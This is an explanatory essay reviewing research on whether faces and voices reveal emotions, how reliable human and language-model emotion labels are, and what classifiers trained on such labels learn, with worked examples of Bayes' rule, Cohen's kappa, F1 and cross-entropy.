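The associations were similar in all 12 world regions the team compared. Faces that the network labelled "amusement" tended to appear with practical jokes, and faces it labelled "pain" with weightlifting. The second network might have used people's faces to decide what the context was, so the team repeated the exercise on another three million videos, taking the context only from the words that accompanied each video. They found similar but slightly weaker associations.

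Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed its use of video and context but objected to the ratings. All the raters came from one culture and region, and they had to choose emotion words such as "anger" when they might have preferred a description such as "scowl". A network trained on their choices will label faces from around the world according to those raters' beliefs. If Indian raters call a certain open-mouthed face "triumph", the network will give a similar face in Brazil the same label, whether or not Brazilians would.

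The objection seems right about the labels, but much of the finding doesn't depend on them. If we renamed "triumph" as "pattern 9", the pattern would still turn up at sporting events in many parts of the world, which would be surprising if facial movements were mostly local custom. Removing the label does remove the link to a feeling, but Cowen didn't claim one. He told Scientific American that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

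### What faces do when people feel something

Barrett and four colleagues from different research traditions reviewed the evidence on what they call the common view, that particular facial configurations reveal particular emotions. They set four tests, illustrated here with scowling and anger. Scowling is a *reliable* expression of anger if people usually scowl when angry, and a *specific* one if they rarely scowl otherwise. The pattern should be *generalizable*, holding across studies, situations and populations. To show *validity*, researchers need good independent evidence that the people who scowl are angry.

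For reliability and specificity, they counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These cut-offs come from research on how people label faces, some of it by supporters of basic emotion theory. The cut-offs are conventions, and someone could fairly argue for different ones.

The main evidence on reliability is a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which pools 76 studies and 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people something meant to provoke an emotion, asked them what they felt, and recorded their facial movements. Barrett and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.31 between the predicted facial movements and the measured emotion, with averages for individual emotions from 0.06 to 0.45. At 0.31, differences in one measure account for about a tenth of the differences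 in the other. In studies that counted how often the predicted face appeared during an emotion, it appeared 22% of the time on average, and no more than 35% of the time for any one emotion.

Results outside the laboratory look similar. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks, wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to show real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

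Supporters of basic emotion theory can explain such results. People hide their feelings, follow rules about which emotions they may show, and differ in their facial muscles. Emotions induced in the laboratory may also be too mild to produce a full expression. A weak correlation might also reflect poor measures of emotion. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective test for whether someone is angry, so researchers mostly rely on self-reports or on their own judgment of what a film clip should make people feel.

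These are good reasons not to conclude that anger and scowling are barely connected, but they don't help an observer much. If angry people often suppress a scowl, the observer will miss their anger just as if they had never been inclined to scowl.

Researchers can test the social-rules explanation on babies, since an eleven-month-old hasn't learned to mask anger. In one experiment, Linda Camras and colleagues frightened infants with a growling toy gorilla head and annoyed them by holding their arms. Adults could tell from the infants' bodies which situation they were in, but the infants' faces didn't show the distinct expressions the theory predicts for fear and anger.

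*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* counts the same experiment as evidence of universality, because it found no major differences between American, Chinese and Japanese infants. Both interpretations can be correct, since babies everywhere may make the same face for both fear and anger.

That review covers 21 studies of how people in different cultures produce expressions. Spontaneous expressions were largely shared, although their intensity and frequency varied. Athletes from different countries, for example, looked much alike just after winning or losing, then adjusted their faces according to local norms. Posed expressions differed more. A study of 22 emotions posed in five countries found common core movements but also 104 local "accents", such as an open-mouthed lip pucker that Indian participants often used for positive emotions.

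The review sometimes seems to conflict with Barrett and colleagues, who note that other researchers failed to replicate some of the findings on athletes. But the two reviews mostly address different questions. If people in every country scowl during three angry episodes in ten, scowling is both universal and unreliable. The evidence for universality is also incomplete. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society.

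People blind from birth can't have copied expressions from others' faces, yet their faces spontaneously make much the same range of movements as sighted people's. This suggests that some of these movements are inborn. But when researchers asked both groups to pose expressions, sighted people came closer to the textbook versions than blind people did, so posing seems to depend partly on having seen what others expect.

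### What a scowl tells an observer

An observer has to reason backwards, from the face to the feeling. Suppose that 10% of people are angry, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 5% of everyone else does too. Of 1,000 people, 100 are angry and 30 of those scowl. Another 45 people scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or facing the sun. So 75 people are scowling and 30 of them are angry, which means that a scowl indicates anger only 40% of the time. In symbols, with A for angry and S for scowling,

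p(A | S) = p(S | A) p(A) / [p(S | A) p(A) + p(S | not A) p(not A)] = 0.03 / 0.075 = 0.4.

A scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%. But an observer who called every scowling person angry would be wrong more often than right, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry people. The absence of a scowl is only weak evidence against anger, because about 8% of the people who aren't scowling are angry, compared with 10% of the whole group.

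How reliably a scowl indicates anger depends heavily on the setting. The same scowl would indicate anger about 86% of the time at a complaints desk where half the customers are angry, but only about 6% of the time in a library where 1% of people are. An observer therefore needs to know something about where the person is to interpret the scowl.

The 30% in this example is close to the average researchers have found, which Barrett put at about 25%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The 5% is made up, and changing it can change the result a lot. If only one calm person in a thousand scowled, 97% of scowling people would be angry, even though most angry people still wouldn't scowl. So low reliability alone doesn't show that scowls are poor evidence. We also need the rate among people who aren't angry,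 and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report it.

### How multiple-choice tests raise agreement

People who label posed photographs agree far more than these results suggest. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) describes a large meta-analysis by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady in which participants gave the expected answer about 85% of the time in Western cultures and 72% of the time in cultures less similar to the United States. But 95% of the studies used forced choice, in which participants must pick from a short list of words or faces.

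When people must choose from a short list of emotions, someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled, hungry or keen to be left alone can't say so. The closest option may be "anger".

A list also lets people score well while knowing much less than the test is supposed to measure. Someone might be able to tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it looks energetic or subdued. If the options are anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, this person always gets happiness right because it is the only pleasant option, and sadness because it is the only subdued one. They can't tell the other three apart, so they guess and get a third of them right. Their overall score is 60%, well above the 20% expected by chance.

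Participants can also work out answers as they go. Seeing the same faces and words repeatedly lets them learn the intended pairs, and they tend to choose words they haven't used for earlier faces. The psychologist James Russell changed the list of words and got people to agree that a frowning face showed fear.

Agreement drops when participants label faces in their own words. In one study of speakers of several languages, the most common emotion made up only about 25% to 49% of the answers for the faces closest to the six textbook expressions, even after the researchers grouped synonyms. The drop is larger in small-scale societies. Barrett counts 11 articles since 2008 that used less restrictive methods there and found wide variation in what people saw in the standard faces.

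Ekman objected to free labelling on the grounds that much of what a face conveys doesn't fit easily into words. A person might well recognise an expression but struggle to name it. Researchers must also decide whether "upset" counts as sadness, and some languages have no close equivalent of an English emotion term. Free labelling therefore probably understates what people can see in a face, while forced choice overstates it, so it seems safest to trust findings that hold up under both methods. In cities, those findings include a moderate tendency to give posed faces the expected names, but in remote societies much less holds up.

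### Actors, and the effect of context

An untrained person asked to "look angry" may produce a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined what skilled performers do when given a detailed situation instead. The study used 604 photographs of well-known actors from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given them situations such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

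A group of 839 people read the situations without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. The researchers used the ratings to assign every situation to an emotion. Meanwhile, three experts recorded which facial movements each actor had made. The team then compared each face with the textbook expression for its emotion, using the score

m = 2 × (movements in common) / (total movements in both faces).

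If the textbook face has four movements and the actor makes four, two of which match, the score is 0.5. A perfect match scores 1.

For most emotions, the typical score was below 0.4. It was 0.44 for fear and surprise, 0.50 for happiness, and 0.63 for awe, though only two situations were assigned to awe. The actors' faces were no closer to the textbook ones when the situations were more intense. When the situation called for anger, the actors scowled about 30% of the time, and about half of all scowls came from situations that called for something else.

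Le Mau and colleagues consider this far too weak for people to rely on. But only 128 of the 604 situations, or 21%, were about anger. A scowl therefore raised the chance that the situation was about anger from 21% to about 50%, an improvement on guessing similar to the one in the invented example.

The study has limits that matter for both sides. Actors show the emotion they intend to convey, and they may prefer an interesting choice to an obvious one. One photographer wrote all the situations and chose which moments to publish. Photographs also can't show movement, which Keltner and colleagues think carries much of the information. Still, professional actors evidently don't think the textbook face is usually the best way to convey an emotion.

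The researchers also tested how much context affects observers. Some people rated only the faces, some rated only the situations, and others rated each face together with its situation. Ratings of the face in context correlated more strongly with ratings of the situation alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). Observers used the face but relied more on the situation, except for anger, where the face contributed more.

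Barrett gives the example of a cropped photograph in which a woman with tightly shut eyes and a wide-open mouth seems to be screaming in terror. The full picture shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. After seeing it, a typical viewer can't easily go back to seeing terror.

Context can make a reading of someone's expression more accurate, so it is a mistake to treat its influence as bias. In the scowl example, the setting changed the correct answer from 6% to 86%, so an observer who ignored it would do worse. But context can also mislead, as when the aunt who knows she chose the jumper with great care sees more delight in the smile than is there.

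### Voices

Emotion affects the voice partly by affecting the body. A frightened person breathes faster and tenses many muscles, including those of the larynx. Tighter vocal folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch, and more air pressure from the lungs makes the voice louder. These changes can happen without the speaker intending them, and the caller who said "I'm fine" in a shaking voice was trying to prevent them.

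Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and found fairly consistent patterns. Angry speech tends to be fast, loud and high-pitched, with a lot of energy at the higher frequencies, which makes it sound sharp. Happy speech is also fast, fairly loud and high-pitched, and its pitch varies a good deal. Fearful speech is usually fast and high-pitched too. Sad speech is slower, quieter and lower, with more pauses.

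Three of these four descriptions are similar. Pitch, loudness and speed show whether a speaker is excited better than they show whether the excitement is pleasant. Someone who hears raised voices through a wall may know that the neighbours are excited but not whether they are arguing or watching football. Voice quality and finer changes in pitch help, but a wall or a bad phone line tends to remove those details.

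Listeners can often recognise acted emotions in a language they don't speak. Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001), in *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, had German actors speak meaningless sentences in joyful, angry, sad, fearful and neutral tones. Listeners in nine countries chose the intended tone 66% of the time on average, ranging from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies and found that people recognised many emotions across cultures more often than chance would predict. They did better with voices from their own culture, and accuracy fell as the cultures became less similar.

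Laughs, sobs and screams seem more likely to be universal, since they involve no language. In *Cross-Cultural Recognition of Basic Emotions Through Nonverbal Emotional Vocalizations*, Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2010) tested English people and Himba people from remote villages in Namibia. Participants heard a story about an emotional event, then chose which of two sounds fitted it. Each group could match the other's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, and both matched laughter to amusement. Recognition of other positive sounds, including sighs of relief and cheers of triumph, wasn't reliable in both directions.

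Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion from Vocalizations*, also went to the Himba, but asked them to describe the sounds in their own words. The participants mostly didn't name the expected emotions, but they did pick up whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant and, to a lesser extent, how excited it sounded. In a second experiment, they chose between sounds and did better than chance only when the wrong sound differed from the right one in pleasantness.

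Sauter and colleagues replied that their participants had done better than chance even when both sounds were pleasant or both unpleasant. Gendron and colleagues answered that the earlier study had made sure participants understood the emotion in each story before they heard the sounds, which may have given them the category being tested. The same dispute over forced choice arises with faces, and it is unsettled for both. The two teams agree that people can understand something of the emotional sounds made in a culture they have had hardly any contact with, but disagree about whether they recognise a meaning as specific as "fear" or only one as broad as "something bad".

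Laughter is useful because researchers can know something about how it was produced. In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2018) played listeners laughs from real conversations between friends and laughs people produced on request. Listeners in every society told them apart more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy ranged only from 56% to 69%, so they apparently often mistook forced laughs for real ones.

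Much of the research on speech uses actors, just as much of the research on faces uses posed expressions. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2018) compared acted and spontaneous speech in 1,877 clips from 23 collections. Listeners rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional, and the two kinds differed acoustically. But when spontaneous emotion was intense, listeners could identify specific emotions about as well as they can in acted speech. On this evidence, acted speech may mislead mainly because it is intense much more often than ordinary speech is.

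But intensity doesn't always help. In *Loud and Unclear*, Atias, Todorov and colleagues (2019) collected cries from extreme real situations such as joyful reunions and frightening encounters. Listeners confused positive cries with negative ones, and more so as the cries became more intense. Seeing the situation removed the confusion, as it does with the photograph of Williams. The two studies are compatible if speech keeps some of its distinguishing detail under strong emotion and screams do not.

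The main objections to reading faces also apply to voices. Actors' speech shows the emotion they intend to convey, forced-choice tests inflate agreement, and a voice may shake from fear, cold, illness or excitement. Evidence also suggests that producing an emotional tone and understanding one are separate abilities. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes patients with damage to one part of the right side of the brain who lose spontaneous emotional prosody but can still understand it in others. Damage elsewhere can impair understanding while leaving spontaneous prosody intact. Listeners' skill at understanding emotional tone therefore doesn't show that speakers' voices reliably reveal what they feel.

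Voices may still be better evidence than faces, because breathing and muscle tension are harder to control than a smile. But testing this properly requires many recordings of ordinary speech in which the speakers also report what they felt, and these are still scarce. Repeating the scowl calculation for voices requires knowing what share of frightened people have shaky voices and what share of everyone else does, and neither figure is well established for everyday speech.

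### Common ground

Defenders and critics of basic emotion theory are closer than their slogans suggest. Keltner and Cordaro, who defend the theory, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between any set of facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Sauter, another defender, writes with three fellow editors in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* that expressions aren't a direct readout of an internal state. Keltner, Cowen and a colleague have also abandoned sharp boundaries between emotions, in an abstract listed by Hume AI, a company Cowen founded. Among the critics, Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, and they say that facial movements carry information.

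The two theories also partly agree on how emotions evolved. van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that both see emotions as helping people respond well to particular situations. An emotion can also have evolved without its own facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions that seem to have no distinctive expression, and suggests that whether an emotion comes with a signal depends on whether showing it helped or harmed our ancestors.

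Researchers still disagree mainly about why expressions vary. Some think that habits, social rules and circumstances modify a typical expression, while Barrett thinks a scowl gets its meaning from its context.

Observers can better judge what someone feels when they know the situation and ask a narrow question. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed Cowen's study for Nature, told Scientific American that nobody could use facial expressions to pick out depressed people in the street. But he thought expressions could help measure how severe someone's depression was during a clinical interview, where the clinician already knows a good deal about the person and can ask about the rest.

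## What emotion labels measure and how reliable they are

Since annotators usually can't ask people what they felt, researchers check labels by giving the same item to several annotators and comparing their answers. High agreement shows that the annotators use the labels consistently, but they may all make the same mistake about what the person felt.

### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose two annotators read 100 posts and decide whether each one expresses anger. Both say yes to 20 posts and both say no to 60. Each also says yes to 10 posts that the other rejects. They agree on 80 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.80.

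Some of this agreement would occur even if neither had read the posts. Each annotator says yes 30% of the time. Two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would both say yes to 9% of posts (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa shows how much better than this the annotators did, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52,

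where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

The correction matters most for rare emotions. Suppose the same annotators check 100 posts for grief. Both find it in one post, neither finds it in 95, and each finds it in two posts where the other doesn't. Their raw agreement is 0.96, but kappa is only about 0.31, because two people who rarely say yes would agree on nearly all the posts by chance.

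Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works with more than two annotators, missing answers and numerical ratings.

These figures vary widely for emotion labels. Three outside annotators labelled some of the customer-service chats that Labat and colleagues staged, and reached an alpha of 0.61. A version of kappa for several annotators was 0.96 for gratitude but 0.32 for annoyance and 0.27 for fear. When the annotators rated the messages on scales, alpha was 0.58 for valence, 0.50 for arousal (much the same as activation) and 0.31 for dominance (how far the writer seemed in control).

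Giordano and colleagues report an alpha of 0.48 for the acted Italian clips in Emozionalmente. Excluding judgements where listeners had flagged poor sound raised it only to 0.50, so bad recordings explain little of the disagreement.

Agreement was lower still in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026). Three research assistants labelled each sentence of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which many researchers would consider too low for the labels to be usable.

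The labels make a better impression when read directly. The two assistants who labelled most of the book made the same first choice for 42% of sentences and shared at least one emotion for 62%. In one sentence the old fisherman, who is eating raw fish to keep up his strength, tells himself to chew it well. One assistant chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation, then wrote in "determination", which wasn't on the list and so didn't count towards alpha. Both seem like sensible readings of the sentence.

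### Why agreement is not validity

If the frightened caller had typed "I'm fine", nearly all of a hundred annotators would probably label the message "calm" or "neutral". Their agreement would be almost perfect, but the label would correctly describe only what the caller meant to convey, not the fear the caller felt.

Giordano and colleagues call the choice between such standards "label authority" and separate it from reliability. Someone first has to decide what the label should record. A statistic such as alpha can then measure how consistently annotators recorded it, but not whether it was the right thing to record.

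In Emozionalmente, individual judgements matched the emotion the speaker was told to perform 66% of the time. Taking the most common of the five judgements for each clip raised this to 79%. The most common mismatch was between fear and sadness. If a speaker performed fear but most listeners heard sadness, a producer searching an archive for frightened performances would want the clip labelled "fear", while someone writing captions for deaf viewers might want "sadness".

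The more listeners agreed on a clip's emotion, the more often their label matched the intended emotion. All five agreed on 1,792 of the 6,902 clips, and they chose the intended emotion every time. The match rate fell to 87% when four agreed, 66% when three did, and 48% when the leading label had only two votes.

That is encouraging for people who rely on agreement, but these speakers were trying to make their emotion obvious. When someone hides their fear well, listeners can all agree on the wrong emotion, so we can't assume that agreement is as good a guide to what people feel as it is to what they try to express.

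### An experiment with people's own posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* compares outsiders' emotion labels for social media posts with the labels chosen by the people who wrote them. Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own posts from the past year. The users ticked every emotion that each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral".

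Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, while the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers combined the answers within each group by majority vote and compared the results with the authors' labels.

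They scored the match with F1, which combines two kinds of success. Suppose authors tick "joy" on 100 posts and the annotators tick it on 50, of which 30 are posts where the author ticked it too. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that are right, here 30/50 or 0.6. Recall is the share of the authors' labels that the annotators found, here 30/100 or 0.3. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4.

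Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare emotion such as relief counts as much as joy. It isn't the percentage of posts labelled correctly.

Macro F1 was 0.32 for the strangers who resembled the author, 0.28 for those who didn't, and 0.40 for the models. Kappa for individual emotions ranged from 0 to 0.45.

With 28 categories, some of the errors must be near misses, such as "excitement" for "joy". Li and colleagues therefore merged the categories into seven broad groups and recalculated the scores. Macro F1 rose to 0.47 for similar strangers, 0.45 for dissimilar ones and 0.54 for the models. Part of that rise is automatic, because lucky guesses are more likely with broad categories and F1 doesn't correct for chance. So near misses explain some of the gap, but annotators also often chose the wrong broad group.

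Many of the hardest posts contained few clues to the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from Reddit discussions, and the annotators couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Some authors ticked "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

Some authors may also have labelled their posts carelessly. Two of the researchers looked for author labels that nothing in the post could justify, and the team flagged 9.2% of all the author labels. They kept the flagged labels in the analysis because an author may know something about a post that a reader can't see. Even if every flagged label were a mistake, they would explain only part of such a large gap.

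A more serious limitation is that authors used the form to label the emotion each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone who envies her sister's promotion may post "So happy for you!" and honestly tick "joy". The experiment shows that readers often miss the emotion authors believe they expressed. It doesn't show how often the readers' or authors' labels match what the authors felt, although the paper presents the authors' labels as evidence about private states.

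### From the feeling to the label

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland to recall events that had caused a particular emotion and that they had posted about with an image. The participants labelled the emotion they had felt at the event and, separately, the emotion in the post. They provided 7,200 posts, and three readers labelled each post in a subset of 1,440.

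The main emotion felt and the main emotion expressed differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Readers' F1 score was 0.25 lower on these posts than on the full set. But mismatches were too rare to explain most of the readers' difficulty, since the average F1 between a reader and the author was only 0.47 across all posts.

The 10% may be an underestimate. Participants began with an event they remembered for its emotion, then labelled the event and the post in the same sitting. Someone who has just written that an event made them angry may be inclined to label the post angry too. People also choose what to post, so feelings they never made public are missing from the data.

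Readers agreed with one another (F1 of 0.57 between pairs) more than with the author. The difference was largest for joy, where readers scored 0.82 with one another and 0.58 with the author. Someone who checked only the agreement between readers would think joy was easy to label and couldn't tell that readers agreed much less with the author.

Bagdon and colleagues found a likely reason by asking both authors and readers to describe the event behind each post. Readers' F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where the two descriptions were most alike and 0.34 in the quarter where they were least alike. Readers' descriptions also resembled one another more than they resembled the author's, so readers tended to misunderstand an event in similar ways. If someone posts a photograph of an empty chair with the words "One year today", several readers might each assume that someone has died, when the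 author is celebrating a year since leaving a job she hated.

This may be why taking the majority of three readers' judgements raised F1 only from 0.47 to 0.48. Voting can only remove errors that differ from person to person, and readers who are all missing the same fact will tend to make the same error. In Emozionalmente, by contrast, the most popular of five judgements was clearly better than a single one, though the two results aren't directly comparable because they use different measures and numbers of annotators.

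In the staged customer-service chats, Labat and colleagues found that outside annotators agreed more with one another (alpha = 0.61) than with the customers' own labels (alpha of about 0.21).

Gratitude is the most striking mismatch because the outside annotators agreed with one another about it almost perfectly. Of the messages that either the customer or the annotators labelled as grateful, both did so for only 28%, and only the annotators did so for 56%. This is probably because customers write "thank you" whether or not they feel thankful, and annotators take them at their word. For fear, relief and admiration, by contrast, more than 70% of the labels came from the customer alone.

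These self-reports also have weaknesses. Only the outside annotators had training in how to use the categories, so they and the customers may have meant different things by "gratitude". The customers were also playing a part. Someone pretending that an airline has cancelled their flight may label a message "anger" because the character would be angry.

### Disagreement as error or as information

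When annotators disagree, researchers can treat the differences as errors and average them away, or keep them as part of the data. The case for averaging is partly mathematical. If r is the reliability of one person's rating and people's deviations from the average are independent, the reliability of the mean of k ratings is

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

In *EmoRama3D* (Liu, Dang and colleagues, 2026), people looked around virtual rooms and landscapes through a headset and rated how pleasant their feelings were. One person's rating had a reliability of only 0.365, but the average of the 13 ratings for each scene had a reported reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three ratings would have a reliability of only 0.63. A dataset can therefore have quite reliable averages even if its individual annotators are unreliable.

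But the participants were reporting their own feelings, so alpha can be low even when every label is correct. If one person feels uneasy in an empty cathedral and the rest find it peaceful, nobody is wrong. The average shows how the cathedral usually affects people, but not how it affected the uneasy visitor. When the participants chose emotion words, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, about as low as for the Hemingway labels, even though nobody had to guess what anyone else was feeling.

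*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines what disagreements between annotators consist of. It returns to the Hemingway labels and adds two larger collections, GoEmotions (Reddit comments with 28 categories) and BRIGHTER (short texts with ratings of how strong each emotion is). It finds several patterns that a single agreement figure does not show.

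Some emotions overlap. When one of the Hemingway annotators chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, probably because many passages express both. Where one annotator chose fear, another often chose anticipation, but individual annotators didn't tend to choose both together. They seem to have interpreted the same scene, an old man waiting for sharks, in different ways.

Some annotators also apply more labels than others. Most GoEmotions annotators used about as many labels as other people who read the same comments, but one used almost two more per comment. A comment may therefore appear to express mixed feelings partly because of who labelled it.

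In BRIGHTER, annotators disagreed more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was. When they thought an emotion was present, they disagreed about its strength to a fairly similar degree for all the emotions. Two texts could have the same average fear rating even if every annotator saw mild fear in the first, while half saw no fear in the second and half saw a lot.

Passages left unlabelled can also look like disagreement. One Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. That annotator's F1 with one of the others is 0.08 if the blanks count as "no emotion", and 0.39 on the 184 labelled passages alone. The 0.39 may overstate their agreement, because the other two annotators also agreed more on those passages than on the rest of the book. Ohman and Koufakou attribute the blanks to a lack of engagement with the task, not to an unusual reading of Hemingway.

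Majority voting removes nearly all of this detail. Öhman and colleagues illustrate the loss with three annotators and one passage:

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feelings | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion | fear |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation | fear |
| Missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | blank | fear |

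Keeping the share of votes for each emotion is better because it preserves the minority view. But the first two rows have identical shares, two-thirds for fear and one-third for anticipation, and the third row matches them if the blank counts as a "no". To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to keep each annotator's answers.

In Emozionalmente, two or more emotions tied for the most votes on 715 clips, about one in ten. Giordano and colleagues needed one label per clip for part of their work, so they chose whichever tied emotion came first in a fixed list. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the chosen label any better supported than the others. But anyone who received only the final labels couldn't tell these clips from the unanimous ones.

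A majority vote can also override the annotators best placed to understand a text. Li and colleagues found that strangers who resembled the author did slightly better than those who didn't. If one annotator on a panel of five recognises a private joke and the other four don't, those four will decide the label.

Some odd labels are mistakes rather than valuable perspectives, because some annotators misread the instructions or click through as fast as they can. Li and colleagues dropped answers that combined "neutral" with an emotion, since the two contradict each other, and removed annotators who did this often.

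Whether to average annotators' labels or keep their disagreement depends on what the label should record. If it should record what one person felt or meant to express, annotators who contradict each other can't all be right, and averaging helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If it should record how people perceive something, a clip that three listeners hear as fear and two as sadness is ambiguous, and labelling it "fear" would misreport what the listeners heard. Most large collections record perceived emotion, so the case for keeping the disagreement is strong for most of the data that developers use.

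### When models supply the labels

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators because they are fast and cheap. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 640,000 model responses at about $400. Human annotators would cost far more for the same number of answers.

Models can also be better than paid strangers at matching the emotion labels that authors give their own posts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models scored higher than either group of strangers, largely because they ticked more of the emotions that the authors had ticked. Their recall was 0.50, against 0.29 for the strangers who resembled the author, while precision was 0.38 for both. The models labelled only 0.1% of posts neutral, whereas the authors labelled 6.3% neutral. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical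 difference.

The human annotators received $2 for labelling five to ten posts, so they may not have thought hard about each one. Beating them shows that models can be useful annotators, but not that models read emotion better than an attentive friend would.

If disagreement among people is informative, a good annotator should be less certain about texts that divide them. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with 2,000 GoEmotions comments and four small models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each model about each comment 40 times, at several randomness settings, and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the human labels. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. A correlation of 1 would mean that the comments that divided people most also produced the most varied answers from the model.

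That figure probably understates the match a little, because each comment had only three to five human labels, too few to measure precisely how much people disagree about it. But an older model trained by other developers on GoEmotions labels reached 0.47 on the same comments, so the small number of labels can't fully explain why the figure isn't higher. Larger models, or models with more detailed instructions, might also do better.

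The models matched people best on emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on emotions that depend on context, such as nervousness and realisation. Three of the four models also applied the disapproval label much more often than people did. Inoshita and colleagues recommend that people check a model's labels for any emotion where its correlation with human labels is below 0.3. GPT-5.4-mini fell below that level for 16 of the 28 categories.

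Labelling texts with several models may reveal ambiguity better than asking one model repeatedly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human annotators on a range of text-labelling tasks, including emotion. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, the models' average agreement with a human annotator was about 0.89 on texts that people found clear and 0.66 on texts that divided them. The models also disagreed more with one another on the divisive texts.

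Agreement between models is limited evidence that a label is right. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compares how three models and three people label the emotion in a passage, taking the majority vote of each group. The two votes matched 58.1% of the time, and only 65.8% of the time when all three models agreed. Different developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models' errors are probably less independent than those of three strangers. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. A high alpha across 40 runs would show only that the model is consistent, and developers can increase consistency by reducing the randomness of its answers.

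Checking a model against human annotators also doesn't show whether the annotators were right. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested how a model that takes in images and text described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of outside observers. In a second study, which compared the model's descriptions with what people said they had felt, the similarity was 0.69. Some of the difference may come from the change of study, or from people reporting their feelings only after the robot had handed over an object. But the model and the observers saw the same visible evidence, and as the title suggests, someone concentrating on a task can look angry to both.

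## What face and voice models learn from emotion labels

Training a classifier on annotators' labels rewards it for predicting those labels, although developers often hope it will learn to detect what people feel. If annotators tend to mistake concentration for anger, a good classifier will learn to make the same mistake.

### What the training objective rewards

Suppose a collection contains many photographs of people with much the same scowl. Annotators label 80% of these photographs "angry", but only 40% of the people were angry. The rest had other reasons to scowl. The classifier can't tell the scowls apart, so it gives them all the same probability of anger, q. Its average cross-entropy loss on these photographs is

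L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50. If the classifier output 0.4, the true share of angry people, its loss would be about 0.84, and further training would push its output up towards 0.8.

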